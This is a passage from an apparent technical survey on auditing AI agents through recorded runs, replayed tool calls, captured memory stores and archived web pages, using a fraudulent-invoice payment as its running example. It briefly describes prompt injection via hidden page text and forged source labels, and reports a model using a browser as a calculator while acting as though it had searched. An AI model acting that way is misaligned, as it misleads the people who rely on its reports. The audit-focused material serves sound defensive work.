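The check needs every account the firm has ever paid, but the recording lacks this data because the assistant requested only the supplier's latest ledger entry. If the insurer queries the ledger as it is today, the results will include the fraudulent payment. The check will then treat the new account as one the firm has paid before and let the payment through. To avoid this, the insurer has to request only entries dated before that morning, or load an old copy of the ledger into a stand-in.

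If the check then refuses the payment, the recorded twelfth reply is wrong, because it reports success. With hash matching, the replay finds no saved reply, because the request now contains the refusal. With matching by name and occurrence, the replay would return the old reply, and the assistant would report a payment that never happened. The insurer can end the test at the refusal, which is enough to judge the check, or call the model live to see what the assistant does next. The assistant might tell the firm about the problem or look for another way to pay. One live reply wouldn't show which is more likely.

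A payment check can also run without the agent. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer that stores the actions an agent proposes and can later check them against a new policy without carrying them out or calling the model. With a year of stored payment orders, the firm could count the legitimate payments its new check would have blocked, which a recording of one bad morning can't show.

### Errors that a replay can miss

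A recording doesn't show what happened inside a boundary. *Proof of Execution* divides an agent's dependencies into pure computation, things a recorder can copy at the time, and varying inputs that nobody captured, which a replay can't cover. Suppose the payment tool also checks a daily spending limit held in a database. If the insurer runs the tool live a month later, when the firm has already reached that day's limit, the tool will refuse the payment and the test will pass even if the new account check is broken. Saved answers can also mislead. If a changed assistant marks the invoice as disputed and then reads the ledger again, the saved reply will still show the invoice as due.

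Parallel calls can also cause errors. If the assistant had fetched its four web pages at the same time, they could have arrived in any order, and a recorder that numbered them by arrival might have matched a page to the wrong request. rr avoids this by running threads one at a time. *Repair or Resample?* records the scheduling decisions, so its replays can reproduce the order of events, though not their exact timing. Chronicle doesn't capture parallel tool calls. It also can't yet reproduce an error that a tool raised during the original run, so if the ledger had timed out once and the assistant had tried again, Chronicle could not replay that part faithfully.

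If a developer forgets to wrap a boundary in Chronicle, the call runs live during the replay and no check detects it. ActiveGraph's strict mode reports such a call only if its result changes a later event. An unwrapped call that reads the time is a nuisance, but one that sends an email will send it again on every replay.

Tools with irreversible effects need a substitute whenever they would otherwise run live. Replaying a saved bank response moves no money, but *The Log is the Agent* points out that it doesn't undo what the tool did the first time. Chawla and Koul advise using a sandbox, an isolated copy in which the tool can do no damage, for any live call to a destructive tool.

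### When the recording has no answer

An unchanged agent replayed from a complete recording makes only recorded tool calls, but if someone changes the model, the instructions or a saved note, the agent will soon make calls that aren't in the recording. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured how often this happens with a large store of saved answers. They let a strong model explore 993 tools on 240 public servers, saved every call, and then used the saved calls to train and test a small model without contacting the servers. Of the 124,765 tool calls in the tests, 33.1% matched a saved call exactly. For another 18.4%, a language model returned a saved answer because it judged the request equivalent to a saved one, for example when a search term was in the plural. It generated an answer based on similar saved calls for 13.8%, and refused the remaining 34.7% with an error.

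These tools were easy to record, because Lu and colleagues had excluded any that needed a login or kept data from one call to the next. The purchasing assistant's mailbox, ledger and bank would all have been excluded. On the other hand, the small model made many mistaken calls for which an error was the right response. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls departed substantially from the known solution, compared with 13.8% in successful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that most refused calls are wrong, but they accept that an agent that finds a valid new route may also get an error.

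An experimenter has several ways to handle an unmatched request, and each affects what the rest of the run can show.

| Remedy | What the agent receives | What the run can show after that |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the replay | Nothing | Nothing, but everything before that point rests on recorded answers |
| Return an error | A failed tool call | How the agent copes with a failure that may never have occurred in reality |
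| Return the closest saved answer | A real answer to a slightly different request | What the agent does next, if the difference between the requests doesn't matter |
| Call the live service | Today's answer | What the agent does with a mixture of old and new data |
| Have a model simulate the tool | An invented answer | What the agent does if the invention is close enough to the truth |

Stopping the replay when the agent departs from the recorded path is the safest way to establish what happened, but it helps little in testing a changed agent, which may depart at its first or second step.

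An unreleased model that acts on live systems during a test may cause the harms the test is meant to predict, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). One compromise is to leave read-only services live and fake the rest. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a large customer-service operation that did this. It could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and the tests found a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. The tests did not cover how the company's own systems would respond, how long they would take or what the agent's actions would change. Even read-only calls can mislead an audit of a past event, as querying today's ledger would in the invoice case.

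### How faithful simulated tools are

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools in recorded sessions of the company's employees using Codex, its coding agent. A second model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. An auditor would have the original session but perhaps not much else, and Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

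The test measured whether the endings looked real, not whether the tools' answers were correct. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge. In the invoice case, a simulated ledger could return a convincing account number that the firm had never paid, and everything the assistant did afterwards would depend on it.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately seven models could simulate tool calls. Each model received the stored data of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's program code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change the call would make to the data. The right answers came from running the code. When a call changed nothing, the models got the data right at least 97% of the time. When it did change something, they got every change right in only 10% to 23% of cases. When a call made three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly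 the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. In those cases, an agent working with the simulator would not notice the error until a later step relied on the wrong data, and perhaps not even then.

Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a simulator can't know the exact timestamp a real tool would have recorded. The main figures are also for models answering without extended reasoning. Still, most of the calls that matter in an audit change something, and a payment typically changes a balance, a ledger entry and an invoice's status together.

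A programmer can write the simulated tool as ordinary code instead. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared such tools with a simpler simulator, using 50 real exchanges with the workplace app Lark, half of them failures. The simpler simulator tended to return generic error messages, while the coded tools reproduced Lark's error codes and formats. The coded tools' responses were also about three times as similar to the real ones. Accurate errors matter in a replay because an agent often uses the wording of an error message to decide what to try next.

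Simulation can also distort the verdict on a run. *Gecko* (2026) had a language model judge whether agents had completed their tasks, using either real or simulated tools. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with both. The loss was modest, but the result comes from one benchmark and a judge that already made mistakes with real tools.

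Errors in the test environment can have a much larger effect on estimates of rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used recorded chats to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. For one behaviour, using the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect environment the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how the model's replies were generated, which they say they have since fixed, and not the simulated tools.

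A reader of an audit therefore needs to know where each answer in a replay came from, and the word "replay" doesn't make that clear. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder has four replay modes, and he promises identical results only for the mode that returns stored model replies. *PACE* reports any run with live model calls separately, as a non-deterministic replication. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool for tracing the causes of agent failures. The tool reports how often the replayed actions matched the originals, without calling the run reproducible. For the test of the payment check, the insurer could report that 21 answers came from the recording, one from a payment tool connected to a stand-in bank, and one from a live model. It could also report that the check used a copy of the ledger from before the payment.

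## Capturing an agent's memory store

Replaying the invoice run requires only the text that the assistant's three memory reads returned, but forking it requires all the notes as they were that morning and whatever the software used to choose among them.

### Four kinds of store

The simplest memory stores are plain text files. Coding agents such as Claude Code read instructions from a file that both the developer and the agent can edit. The file is easy to copy, and version-control software can keep every past version, but the file doesn't show how the agent used it. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 developers who use such agents. For eleven of them, the file had grown so long that they rarely read it in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. Some coding tools also extract memories from conversations automatically, and developers can't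 see which of these the tool selected for a given turn.

A vector database finds notes by meaning. An embedding model converts each note into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model converts the query into a vector, and the database returns the notes whose vectors are closest to it.

A rolling summary is a text that a model periodically rewrites to include new events, often discarding the previous version. A graph stores notes or facts joined by links. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys graph systems including A-MEM, which keeps adding links between related notes, and HippoRAG, which searches by following links outward from a starting point. A copy of the notes without the links would therefore give different search results.

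| Kind of store | What a usable copy contains |
|---|---|
| Text files | Every file with its location and past versions; the rule for loading files into the context |
| Vector database | The notes; their vectors; the embedding model's name, version and numerical precision; the index and its settings; the ranking rule |
| Rolling summary | Every past version; the events that went into each; the model and instructions that wrote it |
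| Graph | The notes; the links, with any weights and dates; the rule for following links |
| Any of these | The time of each read, and any access counts |

The embedding model strongly affects which documents are retrieved. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran 100 queries over 5,000 documents with three embedding models. On average, any two models had only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results in common.

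Running the same model again may not give the same vectors either, because embedding servers also process requests in batches. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, embedded 337 documents with a common server set-up, once alone and twice with two runs at the same time. The vectors differed for at least 332 of them. Wang and colleagues got identical vectors every time, but under controlled conditions. The safest course is to save the vectors themselves. The firm should also save the vector of each query, because nobody can embed an old query again if the provider withdraws the model.

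Most stores also rank notes by more than vector similarity. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for running one agent continuously over weeks. It scores past cases by a weighted sum and returns the top four. The weights are 0.40 for vector similarity, 0.25 for matching words, 0.10 each for matching fields, subject area and past usefulness, and 0.05 for recency. By default, Springdrift also halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days. The software applies this decay when it reads the fact and never changes the stored value. A fact saved with a confidence of 0.8 would read as 0.4 after 30 days and 0.1 after 90, so an auditor who loads a perfect copy three months later also has to set the clock back to get the original reading.

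### Why a rebuilt index can return different notes

An exact vector search compares the query with every stored vector. It always finds the closest notes, but it is slow for a collection of millions. Large stores therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the collection and occasionally misses one of the closest notes.

The best-known method is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), which *ACORN* (2024) describes compactly. It arranges the vectors in a graph with several layers. The software adds vectors one at a time and picks a random top layer for each, so most appear only in the bottom layer and a few also appear higher up. It links each vector to some of its near neighbours in every layer the vector occupies. A search starts in the top layer, moves to neighbours closer to the query, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer. The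 upper layers have long links for covering distance quickly, and the bottom layer has short ones for the final approach. The search won't find a note, however relevant, if no chain of links leads to it from the search path.

Two settings control how the graph is built. *Exploiting Structural Properties for Efficient Constraint-Aware HNSW Hyperparameter Tuning* (2026) explains that M controls how many links each vector has, and efConstruction controls how widely the software looks for neighbours when it adds one. A third setting, often called efSearch, controls how many candidates a query considers. An auditor needs all three, but they do not fully determine the graph. The random layers also depend on a seed, and the links depend on the order in which notes were added. If several processor threads add notes at once, small differences in timing change that order.

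*Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) measured the effect of insertion order alone with hnswlib, a widely used HNSW library. On one text collection, adding the vectors in random order instead of file order raised accuracy on the top ten results by about 2 percentage points on average, with a gain of 3.7 points at the shallowest search setting and 0.8 at the deepest. On an image collection whose file order had no pattern, the gain was only 0.1 points. The order of an agent's notes does have a pattern, because the agent writes them over time and its work changes from month to month. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) warns about this case in particular. An auditor who exports the notes sorted by name and builds a new index from them may get one that differs noticeably from the original.

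Suzuki tested rebuilding directly, with identical vectors each time. At its default search depth, hnswlib gave the same results only when one thread added the vectors in a fixed order. Rebuilding the default vector index of the search engine Elasticsearch changed the results of 3 out of 33 queries. Exact search gave the same results every time. Wang and colleagues, however, built several kinds of index five times each with Meta's FAISS library and got identical rankings. They conclude that approximate search is not a main source of randomness, but they had fixed the random seeds and the number of threads. A store that has grown over months of use has had no such controls, so their result doesn't show that anyone could rebuild it exactly.

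The original HNSW paper, *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (2016), reports that building an index with many threads has no measurable effect on its quality. This is consistent with Suzuki's result because two indexes can be equally accurate on average and still miss different notes, which matters to an auditor examining a specific query.

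Some stores also rebuild their own indexes. *d-HNSW* (2026) describes one that rebuilds its index in the background whenever new notes fill its spare room, and keeps searching the old index in the meantime. The firm should therefore save the index file along with the notes. A purchasing assistant with a few thousand notes could avoid the problem by using exact search from the start. Running exact search later over saved vectors can show which notes an approximate index should have returned, but not which ones it did return.

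New notes change search results even when the index works perfectly. Wang and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. About 80% of the original top 50 results remained, in the same relative order. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so an exact search would also have lost roughly a fifth of its original top 50. Deleted notes can affect results too. Elasticsearch keeps deleted documents for a while, and in Suzuki's test, adding and then deleting a document changed the keyword ranking.

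### Reads that change the store

Searching a memory store can change it. Springdrift estimates a past case's usefulness as (successes + 1) / (retrievals + 2). A case with three retrievals and three successes has a usefulness of 0.80, and one more retrieval without a success lowers that to 0.67. Usefulness has a weight of 0.10, so the case's total score falls by about 0.013, enough to reorder two nearly tied cases.

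Lam and colleagues adopt the formula w = exp(−(t/η)^κ) for a note's relevance, where t is the time since its last successful retrieval, η sets the speed of the decay and κ sets its shape. With η at 30 days, κ at 1 and a cut-off of 0.2, a note that has not been retrieved for 45 days scores 0.22 and will drop out of searches four days later. If an auditor's search retrieves it on day 45, its score returns to 1 and it stays available for another seven weeks. An auditor should therefore search a copy rather than the live store.

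Consolidation, in which software merges or rewrites notes in the background to keep the store small and consistent, changes the store without any search. Springdrift merges cases that are more than 92% similar by its own measure, drops old failures that have low confidence and no lesson, and, when facts conflict, keeps the one with the higher confidence. If the purchasing assistant's store worked this way and held two account numbers for the same supplier, only one would remain in the working memory, and a copy made after the merge might not show the conflict.

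### Copying the store or rebuilding it from a log

A copy captures the store exactly, including its index, but only as it was at the time of copying. A log of writes lets an auditor rebuild the store as it was at any point in the sequence, and it also shows where each note came from. But rebuilding takes time, requires the version of the software that made the original, and produces the wrong state if the log omits anything that affected the store, such as reads that changed a count.

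*ChronoMem* (2026) records every write to memory as an event in an append-only log and also saves a snapshot of the whole memory for each version. To restore an earlier version, it loads the snapshot instead of replaying the log, but keeping the snapshots takes more storage.

A log of the original events is not enough to rebuild a memory store when a model wrote some of the notes, because the model may write something different the second time. Suzuki sent each of 70 requests five times in one day, unchanged, to current OpenAI and Anthropic models, asking for a verdict on a medical-device document with a short explanation. The two OpenAI models and the two Claude 5.5 models worded the explanation differently on all 70 requests, and the verdict changed on 6 to 18 of them, depending on the model and the route to it. A firm that tried to regenerate six months of summaries would face the same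 variation at every step, and an early difference would carry through to the end because each summary builds on the one before. The provider might also have retired the model by then.

The remedy is to save the summarising call's reply, so that the rebuild inserts the saved text instead of calling the model again. Saving the call's input and the model's identifier as well lets an auditor check the summary against the original text.

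Rebuilding without saved replies can work if every stage is deterministic. Suzuki built a pipeline that read 337 documents, indexed them and produced 776 assessments with an open-weight model on the company's own servers. The stored vectors, retrieved passages and final text were bit-for-bit identical after interruptions, on another day, with the documents in a different order, and on another machine with the same graphics processor. On a different model of graphics processor, the retrieved passages changed for 126 of the 776 assessments, perhaps partly because the software had also read some scanned pages differently. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the work. Few firms will run their agents under such strict controls, and a saved summary stays the same when the hardware changes.

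### Springdrift's 23 days

Springdrift is the most complete published example of an agent whose memory is designed for audit. It keeps ten records, including facts, past cases, tasks, messages and summaries of each work cycle, and only adds lines to them. Replaying those lines in order produces the current state of the memory. The memory directory is also a Git repository, and by default the software commits changes every five minutes. A model writes the summary after each cycle, and the system saves the text, so rebuilding the memory doesn't require the model.

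Brady ran one instance for 23 days, 19 of them operating days, with a single operator. It produced 24,035 log entries and 41.3 megabytes of records. To show how an audit would work, Brady reconstructed one cycle from 28 March with a separate program that only reads the log files. The logs show that the input passed its safety checks and that the system classed it as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. In the next 56 seconds, the agent made six model calls and five tool calls, two to write to memory and three to look up earlier cycles. An outsider could follow that sequence without access to the running system. Brady did not rerun the cycle, so the example does not show whether the same thing would happen again.

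Brady claims that the design makes every decision reconstructable, but the same deployment had gaps in its records. On 15 March the agent reported that the previous day's cycle records were missing, although its summaries had survived. On 28 March it found cycles still marked as pending in the log, with no tokens counted, although their tool calls had run and returned data. Brady traced both problems to software bugs. A rule against editing or deleting records doesn't prevent such gaps, because the software can still fail to write a record in the first place.

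A 56-second cycle can begin and end between two commits, so an auditor has to start from the earlier commit and apply the log lines up to the right moment. When Springdrift restarts, it loads only the last 30 days of several records by default, so an auditor who starts it on an old copy with today's date could find much of the memory missing.

### Where a note came from

Even a complete set of versions is hard to interpret if nobody recorded how one became the next. Lam and colleagues describe how repeated summarising distorts a note. In their illustration, "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings, although each rewrite looks reasonable beside the one before it.

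Lam and colleagues propose a design, Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM), that keeps an unalterable log of raw observations beside the memory the agent edits, and periodically corrects the memory against the log. They argue that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites can add up to T·ε, whereas correcting every N rewrites holds the total near N·ε. With 100 rewrites and a correction after every ten, the limit is about a tenth of what it would be without corrections. This assumes that the corrections work, which is the difficult part, since a model would probably have to make them. They have not tested the design. They also propose measuring drift by comparing vectors, but a vector might barely change when one digit of an account number changes.

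Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite measurements of such losses. In one test of compaction, where the harness shortens a long context by summarising the older parts, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. In another test, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim during consolidation but dropped the limits on its use. As a result, a supplier's statement in an email can later look like the firm's own policy.

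Their answer is to have the harness record every time information moves between the context, the session's history, the persistent memory and the outside world. They call each move a state transfer and list eight kinds, five of which directly involve memory.

| Transfer | What the harness records |
|---|---|
| Memory write | The source of the text, its hash, who wrote it, any checks made, and a label for how much authority it carries |
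| Consolidation | The source notes, the new note's authority label, and the notes it replaces |
| Compaction | The identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript |
| Context assembly | Hashes of the recalled notes, instruction files and tool definitions; decisions about which notes to admit |
| Rollback | Identifiers for the saved files, transcript and memory, matched to the server's cache; actions that had already taken effect |

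The rollback record includes the server's cache because restoring the notes may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of open-weight models in which stored calculations from an abandoned branch of work changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Customers of a hosted model usually can't inspect the cache, so their harness can only record that its state is unknown.

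The harness has to write the source label itself, because an attacker who controls a web page can include a line that imitates a trusted source. In one reported experiment, a single planted line caused a simple provenance check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the tool call that produced it fixed the problem.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their system on 240 simulated runs, 120 normal and 120 with a planted fault. There were 20 faults of each of six kinds: injected instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in compaction, limits lost in consolidation, reuse of an old approval after a rollback, a rollback that left the cache in place, and a sub-agent exceeding its permissions. With the full records, the system detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, compared with 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. Simple comparisons without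 a model detected 91.7%, missing only constraints that were lost when a summary reworded them. The system used the full records to identify the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but in only 48.3% without the links between pieces of text.

These results are strong, but the designers chose the faults and had designed the records for them. The tests used no live model workloads, and Shah and Kathrotia say that the model-based check for lost constraints has an unknown cost and success rate on real failures. Recording adds little overhead. Records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds.

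### Which note the assistant read

Suppose one of the assistant's three memory reads returned the note "Trusted long-standing supplier", and the firm's store kept every version. In March the note read "Long-standing supplier, delivers on time. Phone to confirm any change of bank details." A consolidation in June shortened it to "Reliable long-standing supplier, check bank changes", and another in September produced the version the assistant read. The auditor can trace these changes in four steps.

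1. Find the returned text in the recording, then confirm that it also appears in the next model request. A harness may retrieve a note and then leave it out to save space. Springdrift, for example, cuts lower-priority material when its opening block of text exceeds 8,000 characters.
2. Compare a hash of the text with the hashes of all the saved versions. If two versions have the same wording, only a version number logged at the time of the read can separate them.
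3. Follow the links from the September version back through June to March, and from there to the session or email that produced the first one.
4. Load the copy of the store from before the run, set the clock to the time of the read, and repeat the search with the saved query vector. If the same notes come back in the same order, the copy, the index and the ranking rule are probably right.

The fourth step also shows the notes that the assistant did not receive. Perhaps the store held a separate, six-month-old note with an instruction to phone before paying any new account. Under a 30-day half-life like Springdrift's, the note's confidence would have fallen to less than 2% of its original value, and it might have ranked just below the cut-off. In that case the firm needs to change its ranking rule, for instance by exempting instructions from decay. If no such note existed and the phone check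 disappeared between the March and June versions, the firm needs to change how it consolidates notes. A recording of only the three reads would look the same in both cases.

The time of the copy matters as much as its completeness. After the payment went through, the assistant may have saved a note that the supplier's new account works. A fork started from a copy made that afternoon would include this note, so it might pay the same account for a reason the assistant did not have that morning.

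## Archiving the documents and web pages an agent read

The firm can copy its assistant's notes at any time, but other people own the web pages the assistant reads and can edit or delete them without notice. If nobody saves a page when the assistant fetches it, that version may be lost. Suppose one of the four web pages in the invoice run was the payment-details page on the supplier's website, which showed the false account number that morning but shows the correct one today.

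### What counts as the page

A web server answers a request with bytes, usually an HTML file, and headers that give details such as the date. A browser turns the file into a rendered page by fetching the images, style sheets and scripts it refers to, running the scripts and drawing the result. In many agents, the model receives only text that the harness has extracted and often shortened, not the original bytes or the rendered page.

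An agent may read only a small part of what its tools fetch. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a group of research agents that share a cache of fetched pages. Their harness cuts each page into chunks, scores them against the task and returns only some of them. This reduced 6.2 million characters per question to 326,000, so the agents read about 5% of what the harness had fetched. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested research agents on a fixed set of documents and cut every search result to its first 512 tokens, less than a tenth of the average document. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer still appeared in the visible part of at least one document known to contain it. For the others, an auditor who opened the saved document could find an answer that the search tool had never shown the agent.

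An agent's input depends on a page's design as well as its content. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built a wiki, a news site and a shop in web designs from different eras, keeping the content the same across designs. Some agents read a page as an accessibility tree, the outline of headings, links and buttons that browsers build for screen readers. The shop's tree averaged 769 tokens in one design and 3,069 in another, so a supplier that redesigns its website without changing any facts can still change what an agent reads. Annotators also judged pictures, colours or layout necessary or helpful for 59 of the 231 tasks, and an archive of extracted text would lose all three.

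What an auditor has to keep therefore depends on the question.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| What did the model act on? | The extracted text, exactly as it stood in the context |
| Would a person visiting the page have seen the same thing? | A screenshot, or all the files needed to draw the page again |
| Did the harness drop or garble something? | The raw bytes, and the version of the software that extracted and shortened the text |
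| Where did the page come from, and when? | The full address, the time and the response headers |

The invoice recording contains the 12 model requests in full, so it already answers the first question, but it may not answer the second. An attacker can write text in the same colour as the background, which an extractor will pick up and a human visitor will not notice. If the false account number was hidden this way, the supplier's staff could have looked at their own page that morning and seen nothing wrong. Conversely, a banner reading "We never change our bank details without phoning you" might have been an image, which text extraction would have skipped.

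### Recording a site and serving it back

Web archivists store pages in WARC (Web ARChive) files. A WARC file is a series of records, each with a short header giving its type, web address, time and content length, followed by the content. One record may hold a browser's request and another the server's complete response. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) used these files to test agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Its recordings hold a site's HTML, style sheets, scripts, images and video, along with the headers and other metadata needed to imitate the network traffic.

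A small replay server between the browser and the internet serves the recorded site to the agent. The agent opens the original address in an ordinary browser, and the server looks up each request in the WARC file and returns the recorded response. The browser then runs the site's own scripts, so menus, date pickers and sliders work as they did on the live site. Each test run gets its own copy of the archive, and nothing the agent does reaches the real website, so it cannot place real orders or send real payments. People can open the same files with tools such as ReplayWeb.page.

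A recording covers only what someone did while making it. If the agent clicks a button that needs data from the server and nobody clicked it during recording, the replay server has no matching response and displays an error. Unmatched requests can also stop a replay of tool calls. Some scripts put the current time, a random number or a session identifier into the addresses they request, so the address on replay never matches the recorded one unless the server has a rule for ignoring that part. The tasks in WARC-Bench, such as choosing a date or replying to a comment, take a human at most 20 actions. A longer task gives an agent more chances to do something that wasn't recorded.

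A good recording also includes failures. For *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 180 real obstacles on 121 websites, including dead links, paywalls, login pages and blocks on automated visitors. They replay the recorded responses under the original addresses, along with each site's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may not open. They do this because real blocks come and go, so two agents tested a week apart might not meet the same one. An auditor has the same reason to record errors. If one of the assistant's four fetches returned an error page and the assistant then relied on an old note, the error is part of the explanation for the payment.

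*AgentHeal* also suggests that if the insurer reran the assistant after the supplier had deleted the page, the result would mostly reflect how the assistant copes with missing pages. Across 13 models, the average success rate on invented websites was 89.4% without obstacles and 43.7% with obstacles that retrying could not clear. When no legitimate source remained, many agents kept looking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37 steps on such tasks, while tasks without obstacles typically took three to five.

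### Pages that move, vanish or refuse to load

Chen and colleagues tried to download the supporting web pages that OpenAI's o3 model had listed for 1,142 difficult questions. They had to drop 137 questions, or 12%, because they could not retrieve at least one page. The 12% doesn't measure how quickly pages disappear, since o3 had invented some of the addresses and some sites resisted scraping. But a second party who receives an audit with addresses and no saved copies could fail to retrieve pages for the same reasons.

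A changed page may do more harm than a deleted one, because a deleted page returns a visible error while a changed page looks like a successful check. *AgentHeal* includes among its obstacles pages that still load but whose data is out of date or missing details the user asked for. The insurer who opens the supplier's payment-details page today will find a correct account number and no sign that the page ever showed a different one.

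Some sites also refuse automated visitors. Srivastava and colleagues report that they often could not archive websites that block robots or use Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other sites. Such blocks can keep a page out of both public archives and the firm's own recordings, and Ishmam and Marino expect anti-robot measures to become more restrictive. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark that checks whether agents' answers match their cited sources, people had to open the few blocked pages by hand, pass the test for human visitors and save the content.

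*Mind2Web 2* saves the text and a screenshot of each page an answer cites, because details such as product prices change. That suits its purpose, but an audit also needs the uncited pages, since one of them may have influenced the purchasing assistant's payment. The benchmark also loads the pages in a separate visit after the agent has answered, and a page can change between the two visits or differ from one visitor to the next. It is safest for the harness to save the exact response the agent receives from each source, as it arrives.

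Search results can change even when no page does, because the search company adds pages to its index and adjusts its ranking. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues kept the questions and documents fixed and replaced only the retriever, the software that picks documents for a query. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with a retriever that counts matching words and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. GPT-4.1 went from 14.6% to 35.4%. The experiment shows that a change in ranking can make an agent look much better or worse even when the pages stay the same. It doesn't show how fast search results drift, because these two retrievers differ more than one search engine is likely to differ from itself a month later.

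An auditor needs the result list of every search as the agent received it, including the query, the time, the addresses in order and the snippets (the short extracts below each title). The invoice run contains no searches, but a fork that no longer has the supplier's page might well make one, and its results would reflect today's ranking.

### Freezing a whole collection

The firm could instead keep a large, fixed set of documents and give the agent search and fetch tools that work only on that set. New requests then usually get a real answer, if the answer is in the set.

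*RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a fixed set of 10,960,555 web documents from a public collection of pages from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Agents can search the set or retrieve the document at a given address. *RAVine* uses a fixed set because it grades long reports in detail, and the correct content of a report changes over time on the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* has only 100,195 documents, chosen to fit its 830 questions. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours confirming that the documents supported the answers. The collection also includes misleading documents, found by searching for parts of each question.

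*DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong et al., 2026) gives each of its 100 research tasks an even smaller collection, averaging 465.5 pages at the largest size. Some pages hold the evidence, some are outdated or one-sided, and the rest are irrelevant. Its software also strips out navigation bars and advertisements and discards pages that failed to load, so the agent gets tidier text than it would find on the web. This kind of cleaning could remove evidence an audit needs, because software that removes banners may also remove a fraud warning.

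Even when the documents are frozen, an agent can find different ones if the search ranking changes. In *ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents search a fixed set of 570,000 scientific papers, by default with a word-matching method that returns results in the same order every time. Each query can also carry a date limit that excludes papers published later. The software can search a vector index instead, though rebuilding the index can cause problems. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives engineering agents web pages from a snapshot dated 1 October 2026. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues note that the snapshot gives every agent the same access whatever the date of the test, but doesn't control the search rankings or what the models already know.

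Models' existing knowledge matters more as a frozen collection ages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that search agents often guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it. On its questions, which concern recent and obscure facts, models without search answered fewer than 2% correctly. Models with search also scored much lower than on older questions, and their ranking changed, although people needed about as much effort on both. If the assistant's provider has replaced the model since the payment, the new one may have learned from pages published after that morning, and rerunning it on frozen documents wouldn't remove that knowledge.

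The firm's main difficulty is that it doesn't know in advance which payment will go wrong, whereas a benchmark's builders choose the questions before they collect the documents. The firm would have to copy its suppliers' websites regularly, and most of the copies would never be needed.

### Relying on a public archive

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated, public copies of web pages. Ishmam and Marino considered testing agents on it but decided to build their own sites. The archive has a limited number of saved versions of each site, and an agent that follows a link to an unarchived page gets an error. The archive also limits how many requests a visitor can make, which rules out large tests without its permission.

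They ran into these gaps themselves. One of their designs imitates Wikipedia in 2001, but the Wayback Machine had no individual article pages from that year, so they had to infer what an article looked like from the site's main page. If the archive can lack articles from such a prominent website, an auditor shouldn't assume that it holds the payment-details page of a machine-parts supplier.

Even when the archive has a page, it may not be the version the agent read. Liu and colleagues sort possible substitutes for a blocked page by how closely they match it. A copy is the same version of the same work, such as an archived snapshot with identical content. Another version of the work, such as an earlier release of a dataset, may give different figures. Liu and colleagues allow an agent to use one only if no copy is available and the agent reports the difference. A look-alike resembles the page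 in title or topic but is a different work or has no verifiable origin. An auditor could follow the same rules and treat an archived page from two weeks before the payment as another version unless there is evidence that the page didn't change in between.

### Whether results on frozen sources hold on live ones

Frozen sources make a test repeatable, but the agent will work on the live web. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do research. They ran their main tests on a mock search service with a fixed set of saved documents, then repeated them as a check with a live web search service from the Chinese company Zhipu.

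| Benchmark | Saved documents | Live search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (research questions, graded against a checklist) | 72.6 | 65.8 | −6.8 |
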